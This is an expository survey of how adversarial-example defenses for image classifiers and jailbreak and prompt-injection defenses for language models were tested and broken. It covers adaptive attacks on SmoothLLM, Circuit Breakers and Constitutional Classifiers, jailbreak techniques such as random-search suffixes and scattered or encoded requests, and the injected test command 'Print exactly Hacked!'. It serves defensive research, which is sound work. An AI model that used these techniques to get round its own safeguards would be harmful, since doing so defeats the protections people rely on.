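Most image classifiers use an activation function called ReLU, which sets negative values inside the network to zero. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) replaces ReLU with a function that keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. The version with the strongest results keeps a tenth of the values. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are in the top tenth, and the network's output then jumps.

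The designers masked gradients on purpose. They thought it might be impossible to eliminate adversarial examples from an accurate classifier, so they tried to make the examples hard to find. They knew BPDA had defeated earlier defenses of this kind, but they knew of no smooth substitute for their function and argued that any substitute's errors would build up from layer to layer.

Xiao and colleagues tested their defense with four gradient attacks and with transfer attacks, which use adversarial examples made on other networks. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255 per pixel, the defense's lowest accuracy was 13.1% on a normally trained network and 50.7% on an adversarially trained one. The same networks with ReLU scored 0% and 43.6%. The gradient attacks did more damage than the transfer attacks, and Xiao and colleagues took this as a sign that their defense did not share the weakness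 of earlier ones.

But transfer attacks are a poor test for this. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely refute a claimed accuracy below about 50%. An attack that queries the defended model itself without using its gradients would have been a better comparison, but Xiao and colleagues had not reported one.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran ordinary PGD with 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated a lot, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the loss near a clean image and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even for changes to the image of less than 0.1%. A gradient describes only the stretch the image is on, so it can't show what the loss is beyond the next jump.

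They therefore estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random changes to the image at each of 100 steps. This took about two million evaluations per image, so the defense did make the search require more computation. But accuracy fell to 0% for the normally trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training with ReLU had kept accuracy at 43.6% in Xiao and colleagues' own tests, so the new function apparently made adversarial training ineffective. This is probably because the attack used in training could not reliably find adversarial examples either.

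### The Odds are Odd

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proposed a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks how the classifier's scores change. The premise was that adversarial examples tend to be fragile, so noise partly undoes the attack and moves the scores back toward the correct class.

Let z be the classifier's raw scores, y the class it predicts and i some other class. The detector computes

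$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z(x+\delta)_i-z(x+\delta)_y\big]+\big(z(x)_y-z(x)_i\big)$$

where δ is the noise. The second term is the predicted class's lead over class i on the original image, and the first is minus its average lead on the noisy copies. The sum is therefore the amount of lead that the predicted class loses to noise. If it loses more than a set threshold to any other class, the detector rejects the image.

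With the largest of three CIFAR-10 networks, the detector caught 99.1% of images made with ordinary PGD and wrongly flagged 0.2% of clean ones. Roth and colleagues then simulated an attacker who knew about the detector by averaging the PGD loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, following the method Carlini and Wagner had used to beat the dropout detector in 2017. The detector still caught 71.4% of these attacks and wrongly flagged 4.5% of clean images. Roth and colleagues concluded that even an informed attacker could not evade the detector, although almost three in ten of these attacks did.

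Tramèr and colleagues found no obvious warning signs in these results, so they looked at the two terms separately. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so it produces images on which the classifier is unusually confident. If the wrong class leads by 40 points and noise cuts that lead to 30, the detector flags the image because of the 10-point drop. By contrast, attacks that make the smallest possible change stop just after the label flips, so a little noise flips it back. Averaging over noisy copies helps an attack withstand the noise but doesn't limit the classifier's confidence.

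A successful attack therefore needs an image with an ordinary lead that noise reduces by an ordinary amount. Tramèr and colleagues got one by picking a clean image x_t from another class and minimizing the distance between the two images' scores:

$$\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the adversarial images. A slower version of the detector, which uses ten kinds of noise, caught 10%. When the attack also averaged the new loss over the noise, as in EOT, the detector caught none of them, which is lower than its false alarm rate on clean images. Roth and colleagues had also averaged over the noise, but their loss rewarded high confidence.

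Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran had independently described a very similar attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019). The attack may not work on every classifier, because it is hard to match another image's scores on an adversarially trained network. Tramèr and colleagues left open how well the detector would work when combined with such a network.

### EMPIR

*EMPIR* (Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran, 2020) classifies each image by a majority vote of three networks. One network uses ordinary 32-bit numbers, and the other two use numbers of only two to four bits. Earlier researchers had found that such low-precision networks seem harder to attack but are less accurate on clean images, so Sen and her co-authors hoped the vote would combine their robustness with the 32-bit network's accuracy.

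Sen and colleagues tested EMPIR with four standard attacks and designed none specifically for it. A vote has no gradient, so they used the average gradient of the networks that had voted for the winning class. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.1 per pixel, 40 steps of PGD left EMPIR with 13.55% accuracy and a single undefended network with 10.69%, a difference of less than three percentage points. They emphasized EMPIR's 15-point lead in average accuracy over all four attacks, but an attacker would use the strongest attack.

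The results for the undefended network should have raised suspicion. Xiao and colleagues had reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network to 0% accuracy with less than a third of this budget. The one-step fast gradient sign method also did slightly more damage than PGD, leaving 10.28% accuracy. The 2019 guidance lists a one-step attack outperforming an iterative one as a warning sign. Zimmermann and colleagues later found a bug in how the original evaluation connected the attack to the defense. It appears to be the bug that their own test missed, which made the attack correct some of the network's mistakes. That would help explain the remaining 10% accuracy.

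Tramèr and colleagues tried the simplest attack they could think of. They averaged the class probabilities of all three networks and ran 100 steps of PGD on the result. This reduced accuracy to 1.5% with a budget of 0.031, so the true accuracy at Sen and colleagues' larger budget of 0.1 can't be higher.

Strictly speaking, this loss is inconsistent. Suppose there are two classes, and the three networks give the correct class probabilities of 45%, 45% and 95%. Two networks vote for the wrong class, so the attack has succeeded, but the average probability of the correct class is 62%, so the loss is low. With probabilities of 55%, 55% and 5%, the loss is higher even though the attack has failed. Tramèr and colleagues knew this and decided to try the simple loss before working on a better one. They mention the case as a reminder that their themes are not strict rules.

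### ME-Net

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *ME-Net*, deleted random pixels from each image and filled the gaps using matrix estimation, a family of techniques for reconstructing a table of numbers from some of its entries. These techniques work when the table has a simple structure, as most photographs do. They hoped that deletion would destroy the attacker's carefully arranged changes and that reconstruction would restore the picture. They trained an ordinary network on the reconstructed images to serve as the classifier.

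Several earlier defenses had processed images in a similar way to ME-Net and failed, but Yang and colleagues evaluated theirs more thoroughly, using three kinds of black-box attack and 1,000 steps of PGD with BPDA. Under the PGD attack, ME-Net with adversarial training kept 52.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.0% for adversarial training alone.

Yang and colleagues also designed two attacks specifically for ME-Net, one on the reconstructed image and one that concentrated on the main structures of the picture. These left the adversarially trained version with 62.5% and 74.7% accuracy, so both were weaker than the general attack. By the 2019 guidance, these results are evidence that the adaptive attacks were poorly designed, although Yang and colleagues presented them as a sign that ME-Net resists adaptive attacks.

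Neither attack averaged over the random deletions. Restarting the attack doesn't make up for this, because every step of every run still follows the gradient for a single random set of missing pixels. The black-box attacks that query the model also failed, but this is weak evidence that the defense works, since randomness disrupts those attacks too.

Tramèr and colleagues repeated the original attack and got similar results. They then used EOT, averaging the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step.

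| Version of ME-Net | Claimed accuracy | Original attack, repeated | Attack with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast reconstruction | No figure | 35% | 15% |
| Fast reconstruction, adversarial training | 51.9% | 50% | 32% |
| Slow reconstruction | 40.8% | Not repeated | 13% |
| Slow reconstruction, adversarial training | 52.8% | Not repeated | Not tested |

The version with the highest claimed accuracy went untested because no trained copy was available and training one would have taken about ten years of processor time. The most similar version's accuracy fell to 32%, lower than adversarial training achieves by itself. As with k-Winners-Take-All, the attack used in training was probably too weak.

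While checking their code for bugs, Tramèr and colleagues also attacked the classifier without the deletion and reconstruction steps. They could not get its accuracy below 10%, which is unusual for a network without adversarial training. Training on damaged and repaired images therefore seems to give a network a little real robustness, as Yang and colleagues had suspected.

### The other nine defenses

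Tramèr and colleagues give no directly comparable claimed accuracy for three of the remaining defenses. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the figures are CIFAR-10 accuracies under attack.

| Defense | How it works | Claimed | Found | Main fault in the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Classifiers | Scores each class with a generative model and rejects unusual scores | No comparable figure | 0%; on MNIST each attack works 90% of the time | The attacks targeted the whole complicated score |
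| Sparse Fourier Transform | Compresses the image first | Over 75% on MNIST with 55 pixels changed | A median of 14.8 changed pixels fools it | No adaptive attack |
| Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy | Trains the network to place each class near a fixed point | 24% | Under 0.5% | The loss did not match how the classifier decides |
| Error Correcting Codes | Many networks answer yes-or-no questions that together spell a code for the class | 57% | Under 5% | Unstable arithmetic spoiled the gradients |
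| Ensemble Diversity | Trains several networks to differ in how they rank the wrong classes | 48.4% | 0% | Too few steps |
| Temporal Dependency | Compares the transcript of part of a recording with the full transcript | No comparable figure | Always fails, with a median change of 46 units (41 without the defense) | Probably an error in the attack's implementation |
| Mixup Inference | Blends the image with others and averages the predictions | About 57% | 43.9% (42.5% without the defense) | Averaged the results of failed attacks, not the gradients |
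| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | Uses one adversarially trained detector per class | 30% and 55% | 11% and 37% | Inconsistent loss |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Rejects images that are too sensitive to noise or too hard to attack | No comparable figure | 0%; under 1% on ImageNet | Four-part loss and a nonstandard version of PGD |

Ensemble Diversity took the least ingenuity to break. Its designers had tested it with a long list of attacks, but three of the main ones were close relatives of PGD and ran for only ten steps. Carlini and colleagues had advised against presenting a "massive table with many similar attacks" not adapted to the defense. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. With 250 steps it fell to 10%, and with three attempts per image to 7%. A different type of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back toward the original,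 fooled the model on the remaining images.

The paper on the error-correcting defense plotted accuracy against the perturbation budget, as the 2019 guidance recommends, but misinterpreted the plot. It cited the steep initial drop in accuracy as proof that the defense did not mask gradients. However, accuracy was still close to 40% at a budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image gray and accuracy should be no better than chance.

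The designers of the speech defense had described almost exactly the attack that Tramèr and colleagues thought was right. The designers' version sometimes failed even with no limit on how much it could distort the recording, which should be impossible. Tramèr and colleagues wrote their own version, and it always worked. They never learned what had gone wrong in the original because the designers had not released its code.

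### Faults of method and missing tools

The cases mostly support Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that evaluators already had the techniques they needed but used them badly. For example, tripling the attack's step size removed almost half of one defense's accuracy, so its designers did not need a new kind of attack.

In ten of the thirteen cases, the designers had left out a test that the 2019 guidance recommends or had published a result that it describes as suspicious. Not all the designers could have known the guidance, since the Fourier defense appeared in 2018 and *The Odds are Odd* in the same month as the guidance. The other three cases are *The Odds are Odd*, Asymmetrical Adversarial Training and *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*. A reader with only the checklist would probably have passed the first two, because finding their flaws required working out what the loss function rewarded.

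However, "method" covers faults that call for different remedies. Some were errors of reasoning, such as an inconsistent loss, while others were closer to programming mistakes. In *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, one version of PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time and another, with a slightly different loss, over 32%. Tramèr and colleagues thought the gap was far too large and checked the code. The designers had written their own PGD, which did not take the sign of the gradient, so its steps were tiny whenever the classifier was confident. They later said this was intentional.

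More advice about adaptive attacks is unlikely to prevent mistakes in code. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, examined Sabre, a defense that the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy had accepted that year. He corrected one line of the evaluation code, and Sabre's accuracy under attack fell to 0%. The designers responded by adding a component that their paper had not described. The new component's code contained another bug, and after Carlini changed one more line, accuracy fell below the baseline's.

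Automatic diagnostics like those of Pintor and colleagues can catch some of these errors, but they did not exist in 2020. The field seems to have had the attacks it needed but lacked good tools for finding out why an attack had failed. Tramèr and colleagues relied instead on long experience, which most designers of defenses do not have.

### Why they thought automation would fail

Tramèr and colleagues state that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. They support this with an informal "no-free-lunch theorem", which is that for any given attack, someone can build a useless defense that stops it. For example, rounding an undefended classifier's final scores very finely would mask the gradients and make PGD fail, but an attacker who noticed the rounding could remove it.

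They also compared their results with AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks that Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. AutoAttack had been tried on four of the thirteen defenses, and it only partly broke two that the hand-built attacks broke completely. It could not run directly on many of the others, such as the detectors.

This is a good argument against relying on any fixed set of attacks, including the thirteen in the study. Tramèr and colleagues ask readers not to copy those attacks as templates, and regard tests with earlier attacks as only a sanity check. But the argument does not rule out a program that reads a new defense and designs an attack for it, a possibility later researchers have tested.

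### Responses and limits

Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues contacted all thirteen teams and offered to share their code or adversarial examples. Twelve teams replied and confirmed that the attacks worked. During the study, the ME-Net team had shared trained models, and the Mixup Inference team had advised on which version to attack. Tramèr and colleagues released the code for all their attacks.

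The thirteen case studies tested whether each defense's original evaluation was adequate, so they did not try to reduce every defense to 0% accuracy. They also did not claim that the underlying ideas were worthless. Some version of an idea might still improve robustness, but its designers would need a strong adaptive evaluation to show it.

Their own figures are upper bounds too. Asymmetrical Adversarial Training still had 11% and 37% accuracy after their attacks, and they could not rule out that a better attack would lower those numbers. They argued that the figures were close to the defense's true robustness because the defense was simple, it showed no sign of gradient masking, and doubling the number of steps and restarting ten times reduced accuracy by only one more percentage point.

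They attacked with white-box access, so their results don't show whether the defenses would help against an attacker who knows less. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) tested this for nine defenses, including k-Winners-Take-All, the detector from *The Odds are Odd*, Ensemble Diversity and Error Correcting Codes. Their attacker labelled training images by querying the defended model, trained a substitute on those labels and attacked the substitute. Seven of the nine defenses improved on an undefended network by less than 25%.

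A stronger attack also cannot reveal every kind of error in an evaluation. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a paper on guardrails for language models, credits the 2020 study with establishing the requirement to adapt the attack to the defense, but describes an error that this requirement does not catch. With the same attack, prompts, defense and judge, the evaluation changed only a piece of text that the defense could read while it was being scored. Depending on that text, the defense showed a significant benefit in three of four test settings or in none.

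## How jailbreak defense papers tested themselves

Researchers were publishing defenses against GCG within two months of its appearance in July 2023. Nearly all the older advice about testing defenses came from work on images. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, examined how much of that advice applied to text.

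### Image defenses applied to text

Jain and colleagues adapted three familiar types of image defense as baselines: detecting attacks, cleaning the input and adversarial training. For most of them, they also tried to work out how an attacker might get around the defense.

In "Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models", Jain et al. limited the attacker's computation instead of the size of the change. The attacker could add text of any length but got only 513,000 model evaluations, the number the GCG attack had used. They saw little value in making an attack invisible, because nobody inspects a chatbot's input for suspicious changes. They treated white-box robustness as an aspiration, because companies keep their weights secret and anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune its refusals away. They mainly wanted defenses to hold against an attacker who lacks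 the weights, but they tried white-box attacks too.

The detector measures perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. GCG suffixes are gibberish, so their perplexity is high. The filter accepts a prompt X only if the average surprise per token is below a threshold T:

$$-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i}\log p(x_i\mid x_{0:i-1}) < T$$

Jain and colleagues set the threshold T just high enough to let through every plain harmful request in AdvBench, the collection released with GCG. The filter stopped almost every GCG attack. A stricter version checks each stretch of ten tokens separately.

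An attacker who knows about the filter can add perplexity to GCG's loss:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{target}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{perplexity}}$$

With α at 0.1, the suffixes nearly always passed the basic filter, but only about 20% passed the stricter one. Raising α further made the attack useless. Cutting the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the attack's average success rate from 32% to 52% and the share of suffixes passing the stricter filter from 17% to 32%.

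Jain and colleagues concluded that, with the optimizers available at the time, the filter worked even against a white-box attacker, although it rejected nearly one in ten ordinary prompts. The evidence for the filter's strength is thin, because a change as easy as halving the suffix helped the attack a lot, so the attack could probably have been made much stronger. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the dropout detector had done poorly for a similar reason.

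The cleaning defense asks ChatGPT to paraphrase each prompt. On Vicuna this reduced GCG's success from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for requests with no suffix, but it lowered the models' performance on ordinary instructions by 10–15%. To beat it, an attacker needs text that the paraphraser will turn into a working attack. Jain and colleagues showed that this is possible by getting another model, Llama 2, to reproduce a ten-token attack string exactly. They gave only one example, which isn't enough to tell how often the method would work.

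Another cleaning method splits words into unusual pieces before the model processes them. Jain and colleagues reported that an adaptive attack built from single characters succeeded against this method 11% of the time on Vicuna, while ordinary GCG suffixes succeeded 52% of the time. By the 2019 checks, the adaptive attack's lower success rate means it was a poor attack.

Adversarial training on GCG strings was impractical because crafting one could take hours, so "Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models" trained on harmful prompts written by people instead. GCG still succeeded at least 95% of the time. The paper left open whether text optimizers would improve, but predicted that if they did, language model security would become more like computer vision, where simple attacks break most defenses.

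### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that randomly changing a tenth of the characters in a GCG suffix could reduce its success rate to below 1%. Their defense therefore makes N copies of each prompt, randomly changes a few percent of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. If most of the replies are harmless, it returns one of those.

They listed four requirements for a good defense, including resistance to adaptive attacks, but the requirements don't specify what the attacker knows. They also proved a guarantee. If each altered copy independently has probability α of defeating the attack, the defense succeeds with probability

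$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies and α = 0.8, the defense succeeds 99.4% of the time. But the vote amplifies whichever outcome is more common, so with α = 0.3 the defense succeeds only 15% of the time. Robey and colleagues calculated α by assuming that an attack fails once a certain number of characters in its suffix have changed. That assumption is reasonable for gibberish, but a jailbreak in ordinary sentences can survive a few typos, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

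SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1%, but it only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. PAIR uses a second language model to write and revise jailbreaks in ordinary language.

For the adaptive test, Robey and colleagues used GCG again. Gradients can't pass through random character changes, so they ran GCG against a differentiable stand-in for SmoothLLM and then tried the resulting suffixes on the real defense. These suffixes were no stronger than ordinary GCG suffixes. The paper presents this as evidence of resistance but, as with ME-Net, a weak attack is the likelier explanation, perhaps because the stand-in differed too much from the real system. PAIR's results had already suggested that readable prompts would be a better starting point than gibberish suffixes.

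Robey and colleagues also argued that the attacker does most of the computing, since GCG needs about 256,000 queries to produce a suffix and SmoothLLM typically needs at most 20 to process a prompt. However, an attacker can reuse a working suffix on many requests, while the defender has to process the extra copies of the prompt every time anyone sends a message.

### Two shortcuts and the reasons for them

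Researchers often take one of two shortcuts when they test jailbreak defenses. Some replay jailbreaks that worked on the undefended model. Others run GCG with its usual loss and settings, or with fewer steps, as Liu and colleagues did with DataSentinel.

Replaying old attacks favors any defense that alters their exact wording. GCG's usual loss measures only how likely the model is to begin its reply agreeably. If a defense acts later, for example by filtering the finished answer, a suffix can achieve a very low loss and still fail. Tramèr and colleagues warned about this kind of inconsistent loss in 2020.

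The main excuse for skipping adaptive attacks is computing time. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that GCG needs about 20 minutes per request to attack a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100, a data-center graphics processor. At that rate, running the benchmark's 400 text requests against one model on one processor would take more than five days. Using expectation over transformation against SmoothLLM would require averaging over random copies at every step, and with ten copies the run would take about eight weeks. The other excuse is that text optimizers are weak, so even a slow adaptive attack may gain little.

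### Simple attacks that adapt

Both excuses assume that an adaptive attack needs gradients. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) used none in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. They wrote a prompt template by hand and added a suffix of 25 tokens. They then randomly changed a few of the suffix's tokens at a time, keeping a change if it made the model more likely to begin its response with an agreeable word. For harder requests, they started the search from a suffix that had worked on an easier one.

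They adapted the method to each model but not to each request. On Llama-2-Chat-7B, the template alone never succeeded, random search raised the success rate to 50%, and the better starting suffix raised it to 100%. The search needed probabilities that weren't available from some Claude models, so the researchers used a feature that let users write the beginning of the model's reply.

R2D2 is the clearest example of adapting an attack to a model. Mazeika and colleagues trained it adversarially against GCG, keeping a pool of 180 attacks and updating a few at each training step because generating new ones each time was too slow. GCG succeeded against it only about 6% of the time, and the method that had worked on Llama 2 reached just 12%. Andriushchenko and colleagues reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse one format, a request followed by a suffix, so they switched to a format that shows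 the model an example to imitate. This raised the success rate to 90%, and adding random search raised it to 100%. The new format was less effective on Llama 2, so testing both models with the same attack would have overestimated the robustness of one of them.

They tested only 50 requests and used GPT-4 as the judge, and acknowledged that a perfect score from it doesn't always mean the answer would help an attacker. But those limits are far too small to explain the gap between 12% and 100%. They concluded that even a large suite of static attacks can greatly overestimate robustness, and recommended trying several methods and looking for each model's weaknesses.

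### What the benchmarks ask

HarmBench and JailbreakBench both appeared in early 2024 to make results comparable. HarmBench fixes reply length at 512 tokens, because Mazeika and colleagues found that this setting alone could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. It also reserves 410 of its 510 requests for testing, and designers of attacks and defenses may not tune their methods on them.

HarmBench included 18 attack methods at its release. Some, such as GCG, optimize new inputs against each model, which is a stronger test than replaying old jailbreaks. But the methods themselves stay the same for every defense, and the rules don't require designers to build an attack against their own defense.

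*JailbreakBench* (2024) comes closer to the older advice. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues write that a proper evaluation of a defense needs adaptive attacks, and that jailbreaks transferred from an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. They therefore standardized the defenses but left attackers free to write their own code. Designers may not use the benchmark's judge inside their defense. The benchmark also flags any defense that refuses more than 90% of 100 harmless requests, which is a very loose limit.

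But designers can add a defense without submitting an adaptive attack on it, and the benchmark's first results came from replayed jailbreaks. The table shows success rates on Vicuna. Erase-and-Check runs a safety classifier on shortened versions of the prompt.

| Attack | No defense | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter | Erase-and-Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80% | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| PAIR | 69% | 55% | 69% | 0% |
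| Popular handwritten template | 90% | 73% | 90% | 1% |
| Template with random search | 89% | 68% | 88% | 24% |

Chao and colleagues call this "possibly the simplest type of evaluation", yet it exposed weaknesses in two of the defenses. An evaluator using only GCG would have ranked the perplexity filter and SmoothLLM above Erase-and-Check. Robey, a lead author on both papers, had earlier reported near-zero success for random search against SmoothLLM on a different set of requests.

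The benchmark also recorded how many queries each attack used. On Llama 2, random search needed an average of 25 queries and GCG needed 256,000. The lower figure excludes the queries used to design the template and find the starting suffix, but an attacker does that work only once.

### Circuit Breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) hoped to end the cycle of attack and defense. Their team included Andriushchenko and several of the researchers who introduced GCG. They argued that a defense shouldn't need to recognize attacks if it makes the model unable to produce harmful text.

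Their method changes the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. They trained a modified copy of the model on harmful texts $x_s$ and ordinary texts $x_r$, minimizing

$$c_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(r_{\text{old}}(x_s),\,r_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big)+c_r\,\big\|r_{\text{old}}(x_r)-r_{\text{new}}(x_r)\big\|_2$$

Here $r_{\text{old}}$ and $r_{\text{new}}$ are the representations in the original and modified models. Their cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term turns the representation of harmful text away from its original direction, and the ReLU stops this at a right angle. The second term preserves the representation of ordinary text. During training, the weights $c_s$ and $c_r$ gradually shift the emphasis from the first term to the second. If a jailbreak gets the modified model to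 begin a harmful answer, its output should soon become incoherent.

The stated threat model covers single-turn conversations in which the attacker wants content that the model should never produce. Zou and colleagues tested nine types of attack, some with full access to the model. The average attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on a Mistral model and from 38.1% to 3.8% on a Llama 3 model, and the models lost little ability. The evaluation was broader than most, but the paper describes no attacks designed to defeat the rerouting.

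The strongest attacker in the study could change embeddings, the vectors into which a model converts each token. Embeddings can be adjusted in small steps, which makes them easier to search than text. In principle, this attacker can also reproduce any text prompt, so it should do at least as well as a text attack. But on the defended Mistral model, the embedding attack succeeded 15.7% of the time, while PAIR, which only writes ordinary text, succeeded 23.3% of the time. Under the 2019 checks, this suggests that the embedding attack was faulty.

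A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, noted that the attack failed most of the time even with no limit on its size, another familiar warning sign. They made three changes to the embedding attack. They used only the sign of the gradient, because the original attack was very sensitive to its step size. They started from a meaningful instruction instead of a row of x's. They also sampled 20 replies per request throughout the attack and counted a success if any was harmful.

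| Embedding attack | Mistral with Circuit Breakers | Llama 3 with Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New step rule and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Also sampling 20 replies | 100% | 100% |

The first two changes required no extra computation, and the two researchers tuned nothing. Part of the last increase may come from giving the judge more replies to score. The researchers checked 20 replies per model by hand and found one false alarm, on a request where other replies had really worked.

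Only someone with a model's weights can set its embeddings, so the result matters mainly for open models. The same attack also succeeded every time on three models without the defense. The result refutes the claim that the defense is robust to embedding attacks, but it doesn't challenge the low success rates for text attacks. However, Schwinn and Geisler mentioned other testers who were finding handwritten jailbreaks, and Nasr and colleagues broke the defense using text in 2025. Schwinn and Geisler thanked the designers for releasing their code and models, which made the re-evaluation much easier.

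Zou and colleagues were more cautious about a variant of their defense that uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's representations and stops harmful replies. They noted that they had tested it only against attackers who didn't know about the probe.

### Anthropic's paid attackers

Anthropic tested a defense by paying people to break it. The defense, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), uses one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the reply as the model generates it. The second classifier can stop the reply partway. Language models generated the classifiers' training examples from written rules about what to allow and block.

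The threat model covers only attackers who want a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to the great majority of questions in one domain, here chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues reasoned that a non-expert would need reliable help with many steps, so an occasional success matters less.

Of the 405 people invited through the bug-bounty company HackerOne, about 183 took an active part in the test. Participants knew the system's architecture but could only send prompts and read replies. They tried to get answers to ten questions, for up to $15,000 per jailbreak. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high on a checklist of key facts as the answer of a model without safeguards. Most participants could revise a submission once after learning which answers had passed.

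Participants submitted 113 reports over an estimated 4,720 hours of work (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). No report contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. None contained more than five answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. The testing also uncovered an error outside the classifiers that let up to 128 tokens through after the system had flagged a reply.

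The best reports mostly exploited the grading, for example by eliciting very long replies that happened to contain items on the checklist. Participants also reworded questions to sound harmless. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the prompts on a model with no safety training, only about 16% succeeded. With both classifiers in place, 0.5% succeeded, but this is a weak test of the classifiers because most of the prompts failed even without any defense.

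The larger problem is that this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version, focused on chemical weapons, that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%. These jailbreaks included methods that the team had kept out of the training data, but the set was fixed. The paid participants had attacked only the prototype, which was too strict to deploy, so the evidence for the practical version came from a static evaluation.

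### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, closed much of that gap. They first attacked a practical version of the earlier design and found two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a request through a longer, harmless text, or have the model answer in a code that made sense only alongside the prompt. These attacks also made the model less capable. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another.

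They then replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the prompt and reply together, and later put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it to flag suspicious conversations. Paid attackers tried to jailbreak all three systems. The table counts attacks that drew answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions.

| System | Queries by attackers | Serious vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
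|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

Four of the 13 attacks on the earlier design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. No one had done this against the 2025 prototype, which refused far more traffic.

The improvement in the second row is uncertain because the counts are small. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities on average, with about a one-in-five chance of two or fewer. The evidence for the two-stage system is stronger, since the old rate would have produced about eleven on average, but Cunningham and colleagues had changed the questions and the payments by then.

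No participant in the bounty program found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage system. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for the system, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is good evidence that hired participants can miss attacks that others can find.

The final system adds probes like those Zou and colleagues tried. It flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used about a fortieth of the compute that the single large classifier needed. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no attacker got the system to answer all eight questions about as well as an unguarded model would. Cunningham and colleagues used static jailbreaks to compare probes with other classifiers, but they also had people attack the complete system while its refusal rate was low enough for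 real use.

Outsiders can't easily check these results. Anthropic keeps the weights private, and Sharma and colleagues withheld some details of the original method for security reasons. Most academic teams also couldn't run tests at this scale.

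## How prompt-injection defense papers tested themselves

Prompt injections are often easier to judge than jailbreaks, because the evaluator can inject a command whose effect a program will recognize. StruQ and SecAlign, two papers on well-known defenses, mostly used the same command, "Print exactly Hacked!", and counted an attack as successful if the model printed "Hacked". This made scoring reliable, but it meant that most of their evidence concerned one short, harmless task, while a real attacker can choose any task.

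### StruQ and SecAlign

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data. Programmers solved that problem by sending commands and data to the database separately. StruQ tries to do the same for a language model. A front-end program puts the application's instruction and the untrusted data into separate sections marked with reserved tokens, and deletes anything in the data that could be mistaken for one of those markers.

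Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to obey only the instruction section. They left half of the training examples unchanged. In the other half, they added a second instruction to the end of any data the examples contained, sometimes after a fake answer that made the original task look finished. The correct output was always the answer to the original instruction.

Chen and colleagues tested StruQ against an attacker who can rewrite the data in any way and knows the instruction and the format but can't change them. Across 208 tasks, no handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time, though some had succeeded 96% of the time without the defense. TAP, in which a language model writes and revises the attack, succeeded 9% of the time on a Llama model and 36% on a Mistral model. GCG succeeded 58% of the time on the Llama model and 56% on the Mistral model. Chen and colleagues wrote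 that StruQ was not yet fully secure.

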